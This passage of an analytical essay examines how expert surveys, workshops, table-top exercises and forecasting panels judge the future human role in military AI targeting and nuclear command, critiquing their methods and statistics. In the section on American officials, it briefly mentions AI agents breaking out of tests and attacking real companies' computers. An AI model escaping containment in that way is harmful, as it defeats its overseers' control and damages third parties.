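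Favaro and colleagues also replaced missing values, but they don't explain in their account of the method what they replaced them with. The choice can matter a lot. Suppose ten people give an average of 4 for weakening human control, and four others leave the question blank. Filling the blanks with the average keeps the result at 4 but makes it look as though 14 people had answered. Filling them with 0, on the theory that people skip questions that don't apply, lowers it to 2.9. Filling them with 2.5, the middle of the scale, gives 3.6. Reporting the number of real answers next to each average would be simpler and would give a truer picture of how much the experts knew.

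### The 2040 end date

The experts expected all twelve technologies to be deployable in all three countries by 2040, but only half of them by 2030. Favaro and colleagues suspect that their questionnaire influenced these answers through anchoring, the tendency for a reference point, such as a number in the question, to pull a person's judgement towards it. The questionnaire offered only 2021, 2030 and 2040, so respondents who thought a technology would mature eventually may have placed the end of its development in 2040.

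The pattern of disagreement also looks suspicious. For almost all of the technologies, the experts agreed more about the future than about 2021, even though the present is easier to know. Secrecy could explain some of the disagreement about 2021. The scale probably explains much of the rest, because it stops at 9 and scores bunch together at the top if everyone expects progress. On AI for cyber operations, everyone gave the same score for 2030 and again for 2040, but they may have agreed because the scale went no higher, rather than because they were certain.

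The study also sets a fairly low bar for "deployable". It counts levels 7 to 9 as deployment, and level 7 requires only a prototype demonstration in an operational environment. So the forecast may be right even if anchoring influenced it. But the forecast reveals little about human roles, because a weapon can reach level 9 with an officer approving every shot.

Researchers could easily test for anchoring by randomly giving half of the experts a form that ends in 2040 and the other half a form that also includes 2050 and 2060. If the second group gave lower scores for 2040, the end date would be the likely cause, although 15 people per group would be enough to detect only a large effect. Researchers could instead ask each expert what year a technology will reach level 7, and allow "never" as an answer.

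### American officials on loss of control

Officials who have written policy may know better than researchers what a government would permit. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 national security practitioners, 87 per cent of whom serve or have served in the US government. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. The think tank sent 350 invitations through professional networks and participants' suggestions, offered $150 for a completed questionnaire, and collected the answers between 30 April and 15 July 2026.

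One question was how likely AI is to operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 per cent, and 87 per cent of respondents put the probability at 10 per cent or more. But the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent, and they clustered at the two ends, so few respondents gave an answer near the median.

The respondents may have had different events in mind. The report describes the question only as "AI operates outside human control". Read loosely, this includes an AI agent that breaks out of a test and attacks a real company's computers, while a strict reading might require that people can no longer stop AI systems at all. Within weeks of the survey's end, AI developers disclosed several incidents of the milder kind, so a respondent with the loose reading could say that the event has already happened. Only 26 per cent of respondents saw at least a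 10 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, which suggests that many didn't have the strictest reading in mind. A Delphi organiser could have asked respondents who answered 15 per cent and those who answered 75 per cent what they meant, and then rewritten the question.

Neither reading is about targeting. If an army sends a drone to find and attack tanks by itself, a commander has decided to leave humans out of the loop, whereas nobody authorises a loss of control. The 33 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how likely people are to give up decisions about the use of force.

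Other questions come closer to that subject. When asked about the military's use of AI, 62 per cent of respondents placed decision cycles too fast for human command among their top three concerns, and it also ranked highest on average. The Hamburg experts had worried about shorter decision times five years earlier, so the worry is widespread among Western security specialists, though both groups may have picked it up from the same debate. Of the 42 people who answered an optional section on nuclear weapons, 62 per cent put automation bias under time pressure among the top three risks.

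The respondents also chose red lines that they would propose for AI. While 96 per cent wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, only 56 per cent chose a ban on lethal autonomy without human authorisation. These answers are normative, so they don't predict what the Pentagon will do. Because the same people answered the same question, the gap of 40 percentage points suggests much firmer support for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear weapons than for weapons in general. The other 44 per cent didn't necessarily oppose the ban, since they may have left the box unticked out of indifference or doubt about the wording.

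### What 111 people can represent

In a foreword to the report, a retired general and the institute's chief executive describe the number of respondents as "a sample size designed to ensure our audience was not overly biased", but a larger sample only reduces the effect of chance. If worried people are more likely to accept an invitation to a survey about AI risk, they will be overrepresented however many people are invited. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues are more careful in their chapter on methods, warning that the sample may overrepresent people who consider AI an important issue. More than 93 per cent of the respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy.

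If all 111 respondents answered the question about control, about 97 of them (87 per cent) gave a probability of 10 per cent or more. Another 239 invitations didn't lead to a completed survey. The share among all those invited would be 28 per cent if everyone behind those invitations would have given a lower probability, and 96 per cent if they would all have given 10 per cent or more. The true share is presumably well inside this range, but we can't tell where from the survey.

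Some claims rest on even fewer answers. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) leads with the finding that most of these experts put the risk of AI causing a catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. That majority is 61 per cent of the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, or about 34 people, which is less than a third of the sample. The number is small partly because many respondents felt too uncertain to name an acceptable level of risk.

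The survey also provides a rare measure of how often respondents get a question wrong. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked for the years by which AI with human-level ability in all domains would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of existing. The years should come in that order, because the chance that something has happened by a given date can't fall as the date gets later. Two people gave the years in reverse, and the researchers swapped them back. Another 17 gave years in some other impossible order, such as a 10 per cent chance by 2035 but a 50 per cent chance by 2030. The researchers didn't contact any of these respondents. For the 17, they kept only the 50 per cent year, though someone who misunderstood the other two may have misunderstood that one as well.

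Errors like these show up only because the three years must be consistent with each other. A single probability for loss of control can't be checked this way, so nobody knows how many of those answers rest on a misunderstanding.

### Autonomous teammates in 2023

An earlier survey shows what specialists can contribute when they are allowed to say they don't know. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey at Sonalysts, an American company that wanted to build a simulated task for studying how people and AI work together. The researchers modelled the task on Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a Pentagon plan to connect the sensors of all the armed services so that commanders can decide in hours instead of days. They invited 13 Sonalysts employees with military backgrounds and experience of command, and 12 completed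 the survey.

Five of the 12 gave some version of "I don't know" when asked how teams under this plan are structured. Another five described a grid, with domains such as sea and air along one side and functions such as intelligence and missile defence along the other. Half of the 12 thought the teams had a clear hierarchy. The five "don't knows" were the most useful result, and replacing them with an average would have hidden it. Even people with command experience could not agree on the structure of an organisation that the Pentagon was already planning, which is a reason for caution about confident forecasts of who will approve a strike in 2040.

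McCarthy and colleagues tested the questionnaire by watching one specialist complete it, and they changed the instructions because they expected many respondents to lack direct experience of the Pentagon's plan. Many respondents still answered as though the aim were to evaluate the plan itself. The researchers noticed this because they had asked open questions, and they would probably have missed it if they had asked only for ratings from 1 to 5.

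McCarthy and colleagues assumed that autonomous agents would eventually work with people as peers, and asked how to test such teams well. Their survey therefore can't show whether AI will become a teammate. Its twelve respondents, all colleagues at one firm, are enough to improve the design of a simulation but not to represent the American armed forces. Their answers also predate the wide use of AI agents, so the survey is now mostly of historical interest.

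### Who counts as an expert

Predicting whether a person will approve each strike in 2040 requires knowledge of sensors, military law, the habits of commanders and the politics of several countries. Nobody is an expert in all of these, so researchers have to choose which kinds of experts to survey. Favaro and colleagues selected people who study technology and international security. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues mainly selected people who had held government jobs, and McCarthy and colleagues selected veterans they could reach. None of the three samples was designed to represent soldiers who currently use targeting software. Two-thirds of the readiness scores in the Hamburg study concerned Russia or China, but no expert from either country took part.

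The choice can change the answer. In the American survey, 25 people, mostly specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, answered questions about biological weapons. A third of them thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk that someone develops such a weapon, and another 37 per cent expected it to do so within two or three years. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, a commentator found this surprising, having heard much less agreement from people who build biological AI models or have worked in a laboratory. Security specialists may see dangers that biologists overlook, or biologists may know practical obstacles that security specialists overlook. A survey of either group alone would miss the disagreement. (The commentator also misremembered the result,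 and said that 70 per cent thought AI was already increasing the risk.)

It isn't clear that experts forecast better than other people, and Favaro and colleagues cite research on both sides. They say they wanted to establish what experts think, biases included, and they urge readers not to mistake this for objective reality. That is a fair defence, because expert opinion influences budgets and treaties whether or not it is right. But then the sample has to represent the experts whose opinion matters, which is difficult when researchers recruit through their own contacts.

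Researchers could avoid part of the problem by asking each group mainly about what it knows. Operators could estimate how long it takes to check a recommended target, engineers how often the software will be wrong, and officials what their government would allow. Researchers should then report each group's results separately. In Sigala's Air Force study, the pilots rated the autonomy of small drones covering a battlefield at 2, while the acquisition specialists and professors rated it at 4. Reporting an average of 3 would have suggested that they all expected people and machines to share control.

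## Workshops, focus groups and table-top exercises

Structured deliberation is good at bringing out the reasons and conditions behind people's judgements. Suppose a pilot rates a drone's future autonomy at 2 and an engineer rates it at 4. They may disagree about the technology, the law or the drone's purpose, but a questionnaire records only the two numbers and perhaps a short comment. In deliberation, the engineer can ask the pilot to explain, and the pilot may reply that a 4 would be fine as long as the radio link holds, a condition neither had thought to mention. Deliberation is a poor way to find out how common a view is, because the groups are small and their members influence one another.

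### A discussion from start to finish

Organisers typically choose the participants, brief them, give them a scenario and ask for their individual views. After a guided discussion, the participants may give their views again, and the organisers write up the result. Without the second round, it is hard to tell whether the discussion changed anyone's mind.

An online exercise about an armed drone used value deliberation, in which participants rank options, discuss which values each option promotes or threatens, and then rank the options again. The aim is mutual understanding rather than consensus. The organisers invited 33 specialists in autonomous weapons, and 14 took part, including military personnel, officials, researchers and people from industry. They met in groups of six and eight so that everyone could speak.

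In the scenario, a drone that flies autonomously and carries missiles is protecting soldiers as they clear improvised bombs from a road. It detects movement behind a rock 300 metres from the soldiers and recognises weapons aimed at them. Before the discussion, each participant noted an advantage and a disadvantage of each possible response and ranked the responses from most to least acceptable.

| What the drone does next | Rank before discussion | Rank after discussion |
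|---|---|---|
| Warns the soldiers | 1 | 1 |
| Asks permission to attack | 2 | 2 |
| Identifies the people by their faces with 99 per cent confidence, then asks permission to attack | 3 | 3 |
| Attacks | 4 | 5 |
| Identifies the people by their faces with 99 per cent confidence, then attacks | 5 | 4 |

Before and after the discussion, the group ranked every response that left the decision to a person above every response in which the drone attacked by itself, and ranked "None of these is acceptable" last.

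The organisers took the swap at the bottom of the ranking as a sign that discussion changes people's views, sometimes without their noticing, since most participants said they hadn't changed their ranking. This evidence is weak because only 12 people gave usable answers, and if two options had nearly equal totals, one person could have reversed their order. There was also no comparison group that ranked the options twice without discussing them in between.

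The conversation was more informative than the rankings. Military participants thought the 99 per cent figure made the drone more reliable, while an expert in computer vision thought it was too uncertain. Both could be reasonable, depending on what the figure measures. If it means that the software wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilians, a drone that looks at 1,000 civilians and 10 fighters will flag about 10 of each, so about half of the people it flags will be civilians. If it means that 99 out of 100 flagged people are fighters, the drone is far safer. If participants had only filled in a form, they might never have found out that they read the number differently.

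### Control at each step of an attack

In a table-top exercise, participants talk through a fictional operation. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) ran six of them between September 2020 and June 2021, with 198 experts from 75 countries. *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand, 2021) describes how the experts chose a suitable level of human control for each step of an attack.

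The experts rated each step using four options: full direct control with no autonomy, or a human in, on or off the loop (most writers say "out of" rather than "off"). Rating each step separately avoids a problem with Sigala's Air Force study, in which a single rating covered both flying and firing. The experts first rated the steps in general and then in four scenarios, all on land in a war between two states. The scenarios differed in whether the target was fixed or mobile, whether anyone was inside it, whether its location was known, and how much danger civilians faced.

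| Step | What the experts preferred |
|---|---|
| Find, fix and track the target | Technical and military experts tended towards on or off the loop; legal experts preferred in the loop where civilians were at greater risk |
| Make the final checks on risk and legality | Where civilians were at greater risk, legal experts leaned towards full direct control, while the others were open to in the loop; where the risk was lower, all accepted looser control |
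| Attack | The strictest control in most scenarios; an almost equal split across all four options if the location was known and civilians were in little or no danger |
| Assess the result and decide whether to attack again | Technical and legal experts favoured direct control or in the loop; military experts spread across in, on and off |

Few participants chose full direct control throughout or a human off the loop throughout, but they did not reach a consensus.

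The differences between the professions are hard to interpret, and averaging their answers mixes three different questions, because the engineers took "suitable" to mean technically feasible, the officers militarily desirable and the lawyers legally permissible. An engineer who chose "off the loop" for tracking a target meant that a machine could do it, and may have agreed with a lawyer who thought it shouldn't.

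The discussion also revealed a conflict, which the scores would not have shown, between the lawyers' main condition for limiting the human role and some military experts' reason for wanting autonomy. The lawyers thought it might be acceptable for a person merely to validate or veto the machine's actions, but they assumed that the operator and the weapon could always communicate, and wanted special safeguards if they could not. Some military experts valued autonomy precisely because it lets a weapon keep operating without communications, while others objected that a commander who loses contact can no longer intervene.

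Persi Paoli and colleagues conclude that systems which perform every step without human control or supervision are not feasible, desirable or permissible. The exercises cannot support so broad a conclusion, because none of the scenarios was at sea or in the air, and the organisers had warned against applying arguments from these scenarios to other contexts. The judgement about feasibility is also dated. At the time, technical experts regarded AI that can transfer learning between tasks as an aspiration. General-purpose models now do this routinely, although doing it on a battlefield where the enemy jams sensors and disguises targets is harder.

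The exercises also covered only the final stage of using a weapon. The organisers left out development, testing and purchase. After a pilot exercise, they set aside earlier military decisions, such as approving targets and writing the rules of engagement, which they planned to cover in later exercises. Readers therefore can't judge from the results how much control people could exercise through design or authorisation.

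### Shared principles and disputed limits

In January 2024, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) held a scenario exercise on two invented weapons: a loitering munition that attacks armoured vehicles and another that attacks people. SIPRI invented them so that everyone would have the same weapons in mind. Bruun (2024) explains in *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that governments struggle to set limits in the abstract, because the right limit depends on the weapon and its surroundings. Over two days, 22 experts, including military lawyers and government advisers, assessed several variations of each weapon.

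The participants seemed to agree that targeting decisions ultimately lie with humans, but they disagreed about which targets to allow, where such weapons could operate and how they could process data. Bruun suggests building rules around "human agency", the ability to reasonably anticipate and control what a weapon does. By that definition, an operator could make the targeting decision without seeing the target if they could predict well enough what the munition would hit. Someone who wants a person to approve every strike and someone content with approval at launch could therefore both accept that targeting decisions lie with humans.

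Deliberation doesn't always produce reasons, either. The SIPRI participants often set limits on ethical grounds but rarely explained those grounds in depth. A facilitator could have asked whether they would still object if the weapon made fewer mistakes than a soldier. Their answers would have separated those who object to machines killing people at all from those who are mainly worried about errors and might change their minds if the technology improved.

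In November 2022, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the Geneva Academy, a centre for the law of war and human rights, held two expert workshops on AI-based decision-support systems that inform the use of force, a subject that UNIDIR had excluded. The Geneva Academy's *New Report on Artificial Intelligence and Related Technologies in Military Decision-Making* (2024) announced a write-up of "some of the themes" from the workshops. The write-up aimed to provide a preliminary understanding of the challenges and risks. Workshops suit that aim, but a write-up with this focus is unlikely to weigh the risks against the benefits.

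The workshops are also not fully independent of one another. Georgia Hinds of the ICRC contributed to the Geneva write-up and took part in SIPRI's exercise. Neil Davison, also of the ICRC, contributed to the same write-up and gave SIPRI feedback on its project. Several workshops in such a small field may reach the same conclusion partly because the same people attended them.

### Estonian citizens and officers

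*Military AI and autonomous weapon systems* (Pekarev, 2024), a dissertation at the University of Tartu in Estonia, compared the views of ordinary citizens with those of defence personnel. The research team collected both sets in 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

The 53 citizens met online in six focus groups, four in Estonian and two in Russian. They watched a short video in which a remote operator activated an armed ground vehicle, which then attacked an armoured vehicle, and talked for about two hours afterwards. Researchers interviewed the 18 defence personnel (14 officers, two non-commissioned officers and two civil servants) individually, so nobody had to contradict someone of higher rank in front of others. Ten of the 18 had no comprehensive understanding of robotics and AI, so they were experts on armed forces more than on the technology.

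Pekarev read the citizens' transcripts several times and labelled passages with codes such as "human control and moral responsibility". Other codes marked whether a speaker favoured or opposed letting machines choose targets. Pekarev then grouped the codes into broader themes. For the interviews, Pekarev started with categories from a review of 41 academic articles and added others as they emerged from the transcripts.

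Pekarev also used software to map which words occurred together. In the focus groups, "responsible" correlated slightly more strongly with "programmer" (0.69) than with "order" (0.63), even though participants generally held the person who gave the order responsible, not the programmer. A correlation cannot distinguish "the programmer is responsible" from "the programmer is not responsible", so researchers also have to read the sentences in which the words appear.

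The citizens thought machines could extend human abilities but shouldn't make life-and-death decisions by themselves. The defence personnel also wanted people to keep the final decision. They thought a robot might be better at securing a position, but doubted that anyone could turn the decision to use minimal force into simple rules. Nearly all of them doubted that a machine could reliably identify fighters who blend in with civilians. But they also saw that a machine doesn't get tired or stressed, and might notice something a soldier would miss. They thought autonomous systems could require more people than conventional forces, including technicians and legal advisers.

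Both groups held the commander who orders the weapon's use responsible, and the citizens insisted that someone must answer for any war crime. However, a commander may not be able to foresee what the weapon will do. Pekarev responds that using such a weapon is hazardous, and a commander who accepts the risk also accepts responsibility for the outcome.

Focus group participants preferred to defend Estonia with autonomous systems instead of troops, but they would rather face human soldiers than enemy robots. They also thought the development of autonomous weapons was inevitable, though they didn't entirely favour it. A survey covering only expectations or only preferences would not have shown that the two differed.

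Pekarev found that citizens and defence personnel shared three main themes: decisions, responsibility and development. This overlap is less surprising because the researchers had asked both groups about all three. The interviewers also left "AI" and "autonomy" undefined and encouraged people to treat them as synonyms. This avoided steering the answers, but it meant that two officers could agree that "AI" must not decide while one pictured a self-driving supply vehicle and the other the Terminator, which came up in the interviews. Pekarev suggests that the two groups may have given similar answers because the subject was still new to both.

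### Two studies that look to 2040

*Command and Control in the Future* (Lucas, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) is the last of four RAND Europe papers on how British commanders will direct their forces up to 2040. Lucas, Harrison and colleagues expect headquarters to become shifting combinations of people and organisations, some of which the armed forces can neither command nor control. People would build relationships with these partners, make decisions under uncertainty and settle difficult trade-offs. They would also need to be willing to challenge existing models and decisions. AI would help them make sense of complex situations, and automation could partly make up for staff shortages.

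RAND Europe reached these conclusions by building on the three earlier papers and consulting workshop participants. The researchers and the Ministry of Defence centre that commissioned the work chose the technologies and organisational topics together. The conclusions are mainly about what British forces will need, so the human tasks they describe are requirements rather than forecasts. For example, the researchers say the ministry must work harder to recruit and keep people who can challenge a decision constructively. This leaves open whether the ministry will succeed, or whether officers in 2040 will simply accept what the software recommends.

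The US Army War College study *Human-Machine Teaming 2030-2040* (Adams, Shuford and colleagues, 2023) does make forecasts. Five students wrote it, four of them lieutenant colonels or colonels. The general in charge of Army Futures Command had asked which uses of human-machine teaming would be feasible, militarily relevant and ethically acceptable through 2040. Between October 2022 and April 2023, the students interviewed specialists, read public sources and wrote 30 individual reports. They rated the expected changes with the nominal group technique, in which members typically write down their judgements separately, discuss them and then vote or rate them privately. They then averaged the ratings and checked them against the reports.

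The students expect a shift from humans in the loop to humans on the loop. In a command post, artificial agents would replace or assist many staff officers, and the commander would receive their information through virtual or augmented reality. A virtual analyst would collect intelligence and give advice under human supervision. Humans would mostly be on the loop in defence against missiles and cyber attacks, because waiting for their approval takes time. In artillery and other long-range attacks, systems would prioritise targets and engage them autonomously with self-guided munitions. The human role in these attacks would differ greatly depending on whether a person supervised each engagement or had only approved the mission.

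Adams and colleagues define "highly likely" as 71 to 85 per cent, "likely" as 56 to 70 and "unlikely" as 31 to 45. This is a real improvement on using the words alone, since one reader may take "likely" to mean 55 per cent and another 90. But the event being forecast must also be clear. The main forecast is that by 2040 many important systems will highly likely have conversational interfaces, show "a significant progression" towards humans on the loop, have broad AI abilities and become much more robotic. "Significant" is too vague for anyone to judge in 2040 whether that part of the forecast came true.

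The forecast also combines four developments. If they were independent and each had a 78 per cent chance (the middle of "highly likely"), the chance of all four would be 0.78⁴, or about 37 per cent. Each would need a chance of about 92 per cent for the combination to reach even 71 per cent. Better AI helps with all four, so they probably go together, and the true figure should be higher than 37 per cent. Separate estimates would still be more useful, especially for readers interested only in the human role.

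The students had only moderate confidence in their overall estimate, saying that the questions were complex, the time was short and they weren't experts. They also relied partly on indirect evidence, such as the growth of ChatGPT and an Intel executive's expectation that 6G networks will arrive around 2030. This may show that a virtual staff officer is possible, but not that a commander would trust one or that the Army would allow it.

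### Rank, sponsors and the written record

A general who speaks early can change what other participants say. Suppose seven of twelve officers, including the general, would let software approve some targets, and five would not. If three of the five keep quiet after the general speaks, the organisers hear seven opinions in favour and two against, and may report broad agreement even though the group was almost evenly split.

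SIPRI's exercise followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. This protects them from outsiders, but not from a superior in the same room. UNIDIR's participants included experts nominated by governments, who may have felt obliged to defend an official position. Anonymity, as in a Delphi study, would help with both problems, but participants could not question one another face to face. A compromise is to hold an open discussion and take private votes before and after it. If the votes are more divided than the discussion was, the organisers know that some people held back.

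The sponsor can influence the result through the choice of question. The War College students had to say which applications would be feasible, relevant and acceptable, and "hardly any" would have been an awkward answer to give a general whose command prepares the Army for the future. SIPRI, funded by the Swedish, Dutch and Swiss foreign ministries, asked what a mixture of bans and restrictions should contain, although governments still disagreed about whether they needed new rules at all. Sponsors do often know best which decision they face, and a study that ignores that decision may be useless to them. A reasonable safeguard is to publish the sponsor's original question and invite at least a few people who reject its premise.

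The organisers also write the synthesis, where small choices of wording matter. Persi Paoli and colleagues report what "most" and "few" participants preferred, and Bruun reports what they "seemed" to agree on. These descriptions are honest, but a reader can't tell whether "most" means 55 per cent or 95. Organisers could publish the vote count for each option and the best argument from the losing side, and let participants correct the draft.

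Workshop participants also face no penalty for a wrong prediction and may never hear about it again, whereas a forecaster with a public record loses standing. The usual reply is that these studies map reasons and options rather than make predictions. UNIDIR included scores to stimulate discussion, not to produce statistics, and RAND Europe selected a few technologies as illustrations. This is a good defence of most of their work. For example, an official drafting a rule for weapons that lose contact with their operators can use the UNIDIR lawyers' argument without knowing how many armies will buy such weapons.

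The reply does not cover "highly likely" or "not technically feasible", because these claims about the world can turn out to be false. The War College students could have asked whether, by the end of 2040, the US Army will let an artillery system attack a target that no person has approved. Even a map of options can be wrong if it leaves out something important. UNIDIR excluded decision-support software from its scope in 2021, and by 2026 specialists were arguing about whether the Pentagon should count some of it as an autonomous weapon.

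## Forecasting panels with proven records

Forecasting panels are designed to avoid vague predictions, such as the Army War College students' "significant progression" towards humans on the loop. The organisers turn a concern into a precisely defined event with a deadline, selected forecasters give probabilities and reasons, and the organisers report the median probability. Later, someone checks what happened and scores the forecasts. However, organisers can only ask about events that outsiders will be able to verify, and outsiders often can't see the human role in a military decision.

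### From a concern to a question

In 2022, the Institute for Security and Technology ran the most relevant panel so far with Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) describes how the institute imagined worst-case scenarios between the United States and China, then worked out which trends would have to converge to produce them. The two organisations wrote questions about each trend, most of them looking about five years ahead.

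The forecasters were Metaculus "Pros", who rank in the top 2 per cent of the platform's forecasters for accuracy. They were chosen for their forecasting records rather than their knowledge of nuclear weapons, so specialists in nuclear policy helped to inform them.

Most of the difficulty lies in writing the resolution criteria. For example, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, an open forecasting platform, asked whether any branch of the American military would have hypersonic weapons "operationally deployed" with field units or aboard naval vessels by 30 April 2026. The criteria named the sources that would be used to decide the answer, including official announcements and four defence news outlets. Without the word "operationally", forecasters might have disagreed about whether a test firing counted.

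Even careful criteria can leave it unclear whether an event counts. One of the 2022 questions was whether Chinese troops would enter another country's territory, or cross a disputed border, and fight there with at least five deaths. The Pros debated at length how to treat a 2020 clash on the Indian border that killed 20 Indian soldiers. Public information didn't establish exactly where the fighting took place or whether the Chinese troops had crossed the disputed border.

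Metaculus usually recommends a combined forecast that gives more weight to people with better records. For the Pros, it reported the plain median because each of them was already well calibrated, meaning that events they consider 20 per cent likely happen about 20 per cent of the time. The median is reasonable if the forecasters all know roughly the same things, but too cautious if they don't. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and two calibrated forecasters with independent evidence each arrive at 70 per cent. Each one's evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, so the combined odds should be 49 to 9, or 84 per cent, while the median stays at 70. The Pros relied largely on public sources and discussed at least some of the questions, so their evidence probably overlapped a lot and the median was a sensible choice.

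### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20 per cent scores 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does. A forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way.

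Suppose a forecaster privately believes that the probability is *q* but states *p*. The score they should expect is:

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecaster can't change the last term by misreporting, and the term before it is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so an honest forecast gives the lowest, and therefore best, expected score. A forecaster who believes the probability is 20 per cent and says so expects a score of 0.16. Rounding down to zero raises the expected score to 0.20, and saying 50 per cent to alarm a minister raises it to 0.25.

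Squaring the error rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. If the penalty were the plain difference between forecast and outcome, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.2(1 − *p*) + 0.8*p*, or 0.2 + 0.6*p*. This is lowest when *p* is zero, so people would have a reason to call every unlikely event impossible. Metaculus uses logarithmic scores, which also reward honesty but penalize confident mistakes more severely.

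These incentives depend on forecasters caring about their expected score. A contest that rewards only first place can make a risky forecast more attractive than an honest one. The forecasts also have to be scored eventually, and some of the 2022 questions may not close until 2038, so the Pros had little to gain or lose from those in the meantime. The main reason to trust the answers is the Pros' record on questions that closed sooner.

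### Neural networks in nuclear command

The Pros estimated the probability that the United States would have integrated an artificial neural network into its nuclear command, control and communications systems by 1 January 2028, and made a separate estimate for China. Neural networks are programs that learn patterns from examples, and they make up most current AI. The evidence had to come from credible public reporting available by 1 January 2038.

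The network had to be an essential component in at least one of several listed functions. These included planning or optimising a missile's trajectory; selecting, prioritising or optimising targets; and signal noise removal, modulation and resistance to jamming. Wargaming simulations didn't count. A network still qualified if it worked alongside an older system or if an older system checked its output.

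The median forecast was 20 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China. Wehsener and colleagues report that the Pros considered noise removal and trajectory planning the most likely uses, probably with a conventional system running in parallel.

These are forecasts of AI entering the system, and a person need not lose any decision when it does. The two can come apart in both directions:

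| Change to a nuclear command system | Would it count? | Does a person lose a decision? |
|---|---|---|
| A neural network removes noise from a radio signal | Yes | No |
| A neural network ranks targets and officers approve the list | Yes | Not formally, though officers may stop checking |
| A neural network plays the enemy in a wargame | No | No |
| Software with fixed rules and no neural network launches missiles without approval | No | Yes |

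The question doesn't cover the last row, which would matter most to someone worried about machines starting a nuclear war. The question is still useful, because a government that relies on neural networks for targeting may find it easier to rely on them for more. But the forecasts don't indicate how likely that further reliance is.

Many supporters of human control also want AI in these systems. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire recalls that in 2021 an American commission recommended restricting AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. McGuire calls it "profoundly wrong" to summarize this as a ban on AI throughout nuclear command. According to War on the Rocks, Beijing publicly joined Washington in November 2024 in saying that people must stay in charge of nuclear weapons. Both governments could keep to that position even if both 2022 questions resolve as Yes. Metaculus asked its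 open crowd a question closer to the human role, *By 2024, will the next Nuclear Posture Review explicitly affirm that decisions* (2021), about whether Washington would reserve the decision to use nuclear weapons for humans.

The Pros' 20 per cent may have been too low. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2025) reports that participants in its workshops broadly understood AI to be already part of some nuclear command systems, mainly in early warning and signals processing. That wouldn't settle the question, because "AI" is a broader term than "neural network" and the question requires the network to be essential. The question can't resolve to a firm No before 2038, because evidence of adoption by the 2028 deadline could emerge until then.

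### What secrecy does to the forecast

The Pros thought China was more likely than the United States to adopt neural networks, because it had made AI a strategic priority and had fewer old systems to work around. Yet their median forecast was lower for China. The figures from one forecaster explain why:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption by 2028 | 60% | 70% |
| Public evidence by 2038, if adopted | 35% | 15% |
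| Adoption and public evidence | 21% | 10.5% |
| Adoption, if no public evidence emerges | 49% | 66% |

The forecaster provided the top two rows, and the third is their product, which is 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21 for the United States and 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.105 for China. A reader who saw only the products would think adoption was twice as likely in the United States, but the forecaster thought it was more likely in China (0.7, compared with 0.6 for the United States).

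The bottom row shows the probability of adoption that the forecaster should hold in 2038 if no credible report of it has appeared. For the United States, secret adoption has a probability of 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39 and no adoption has a probability of 0.4, so the chance of adoption without a report is 0.39/0.79, or 49 per cent. The same calculation for China gives 0.595/0.895, or 66 per cent, so a resolution of No would hardly change the forecaster's initial estimate of 70 per cent. Both calculations assume that credible reports are never false.

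Scoring can't solve this problem. If both questions resolve as No, the forecaster gets a good Brier score for the United States (0.044) and a better one for China (0.011), though silence is less informative about China. Another forecaster who put American adoption at 30 per cent and disclosure at 70 per cent would also have answered 21 per cent and received the same score, despite a very different view of what the Pentagon would do.

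Organisers could ask about adoption and disclosure separately and publish both medians. Nobody could score the adoption forecast unless the facts became public, but readers would still see which country the panel expected to adopt first. Secrecy also affected another of the 2022 questions. The Pros gave an 8 per cent chance of a Chinese nuclear test by 2028, but generally believed the true probability was higher and that the public might never find out about a test.

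Another option is to forecast only what governments say. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. military acknowledge using an autonomously operated drone* (2022) took this approach for a drone that identifies and kills a person. Asking whether the military will acknowledge such use makes the question easier to resolve, but the forecast then depends partly on how candid the military is.

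Wehsener and colleagues note that large integrations are more likely to become public than changes to a small component. This is somewhat reassuring about complete new command systems, but less so about the human role, which can change without any new equipment for anyone to notice.

### Armed vessels without crews

The 2022 panel also predicted when the United States and China would field an uncrewed naval vessel with offensive weapons outside tests and exercises. The organisers thought such a deployment might signal greater openness to AI and increase tension between the two countries. Technology didn't seem to be the obstacle. The Pros pointed out that Israel's Protector, an uncrewed boat that can carry a remote-controlled gun, had been in service since 2005.

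For the United States, the median date was September 2025, with a 25 per cent chance by May 2024 and a 75 per cent chance by November 2027. For China, the median was May 2026, with a 25 per cent chance by October 2024 and a 29 per cent chance of it happening after January 2028.

The American event has almost certainly happened. On 12 July 2026, three Corsair drone boats struck a submarine and ship maintenance facility at the Iranian naval base of Bandar Abbas. Altman (2026), in *Kamikaze Drone Boats Used By U.S. In Combat For The First Time*, quotes US Central Command as saying that American forces had never used sea drones in combat before. The strike plainly fits the purpose of the question, although a boat that blows itself up is technically a weapon and doesn't carry one.

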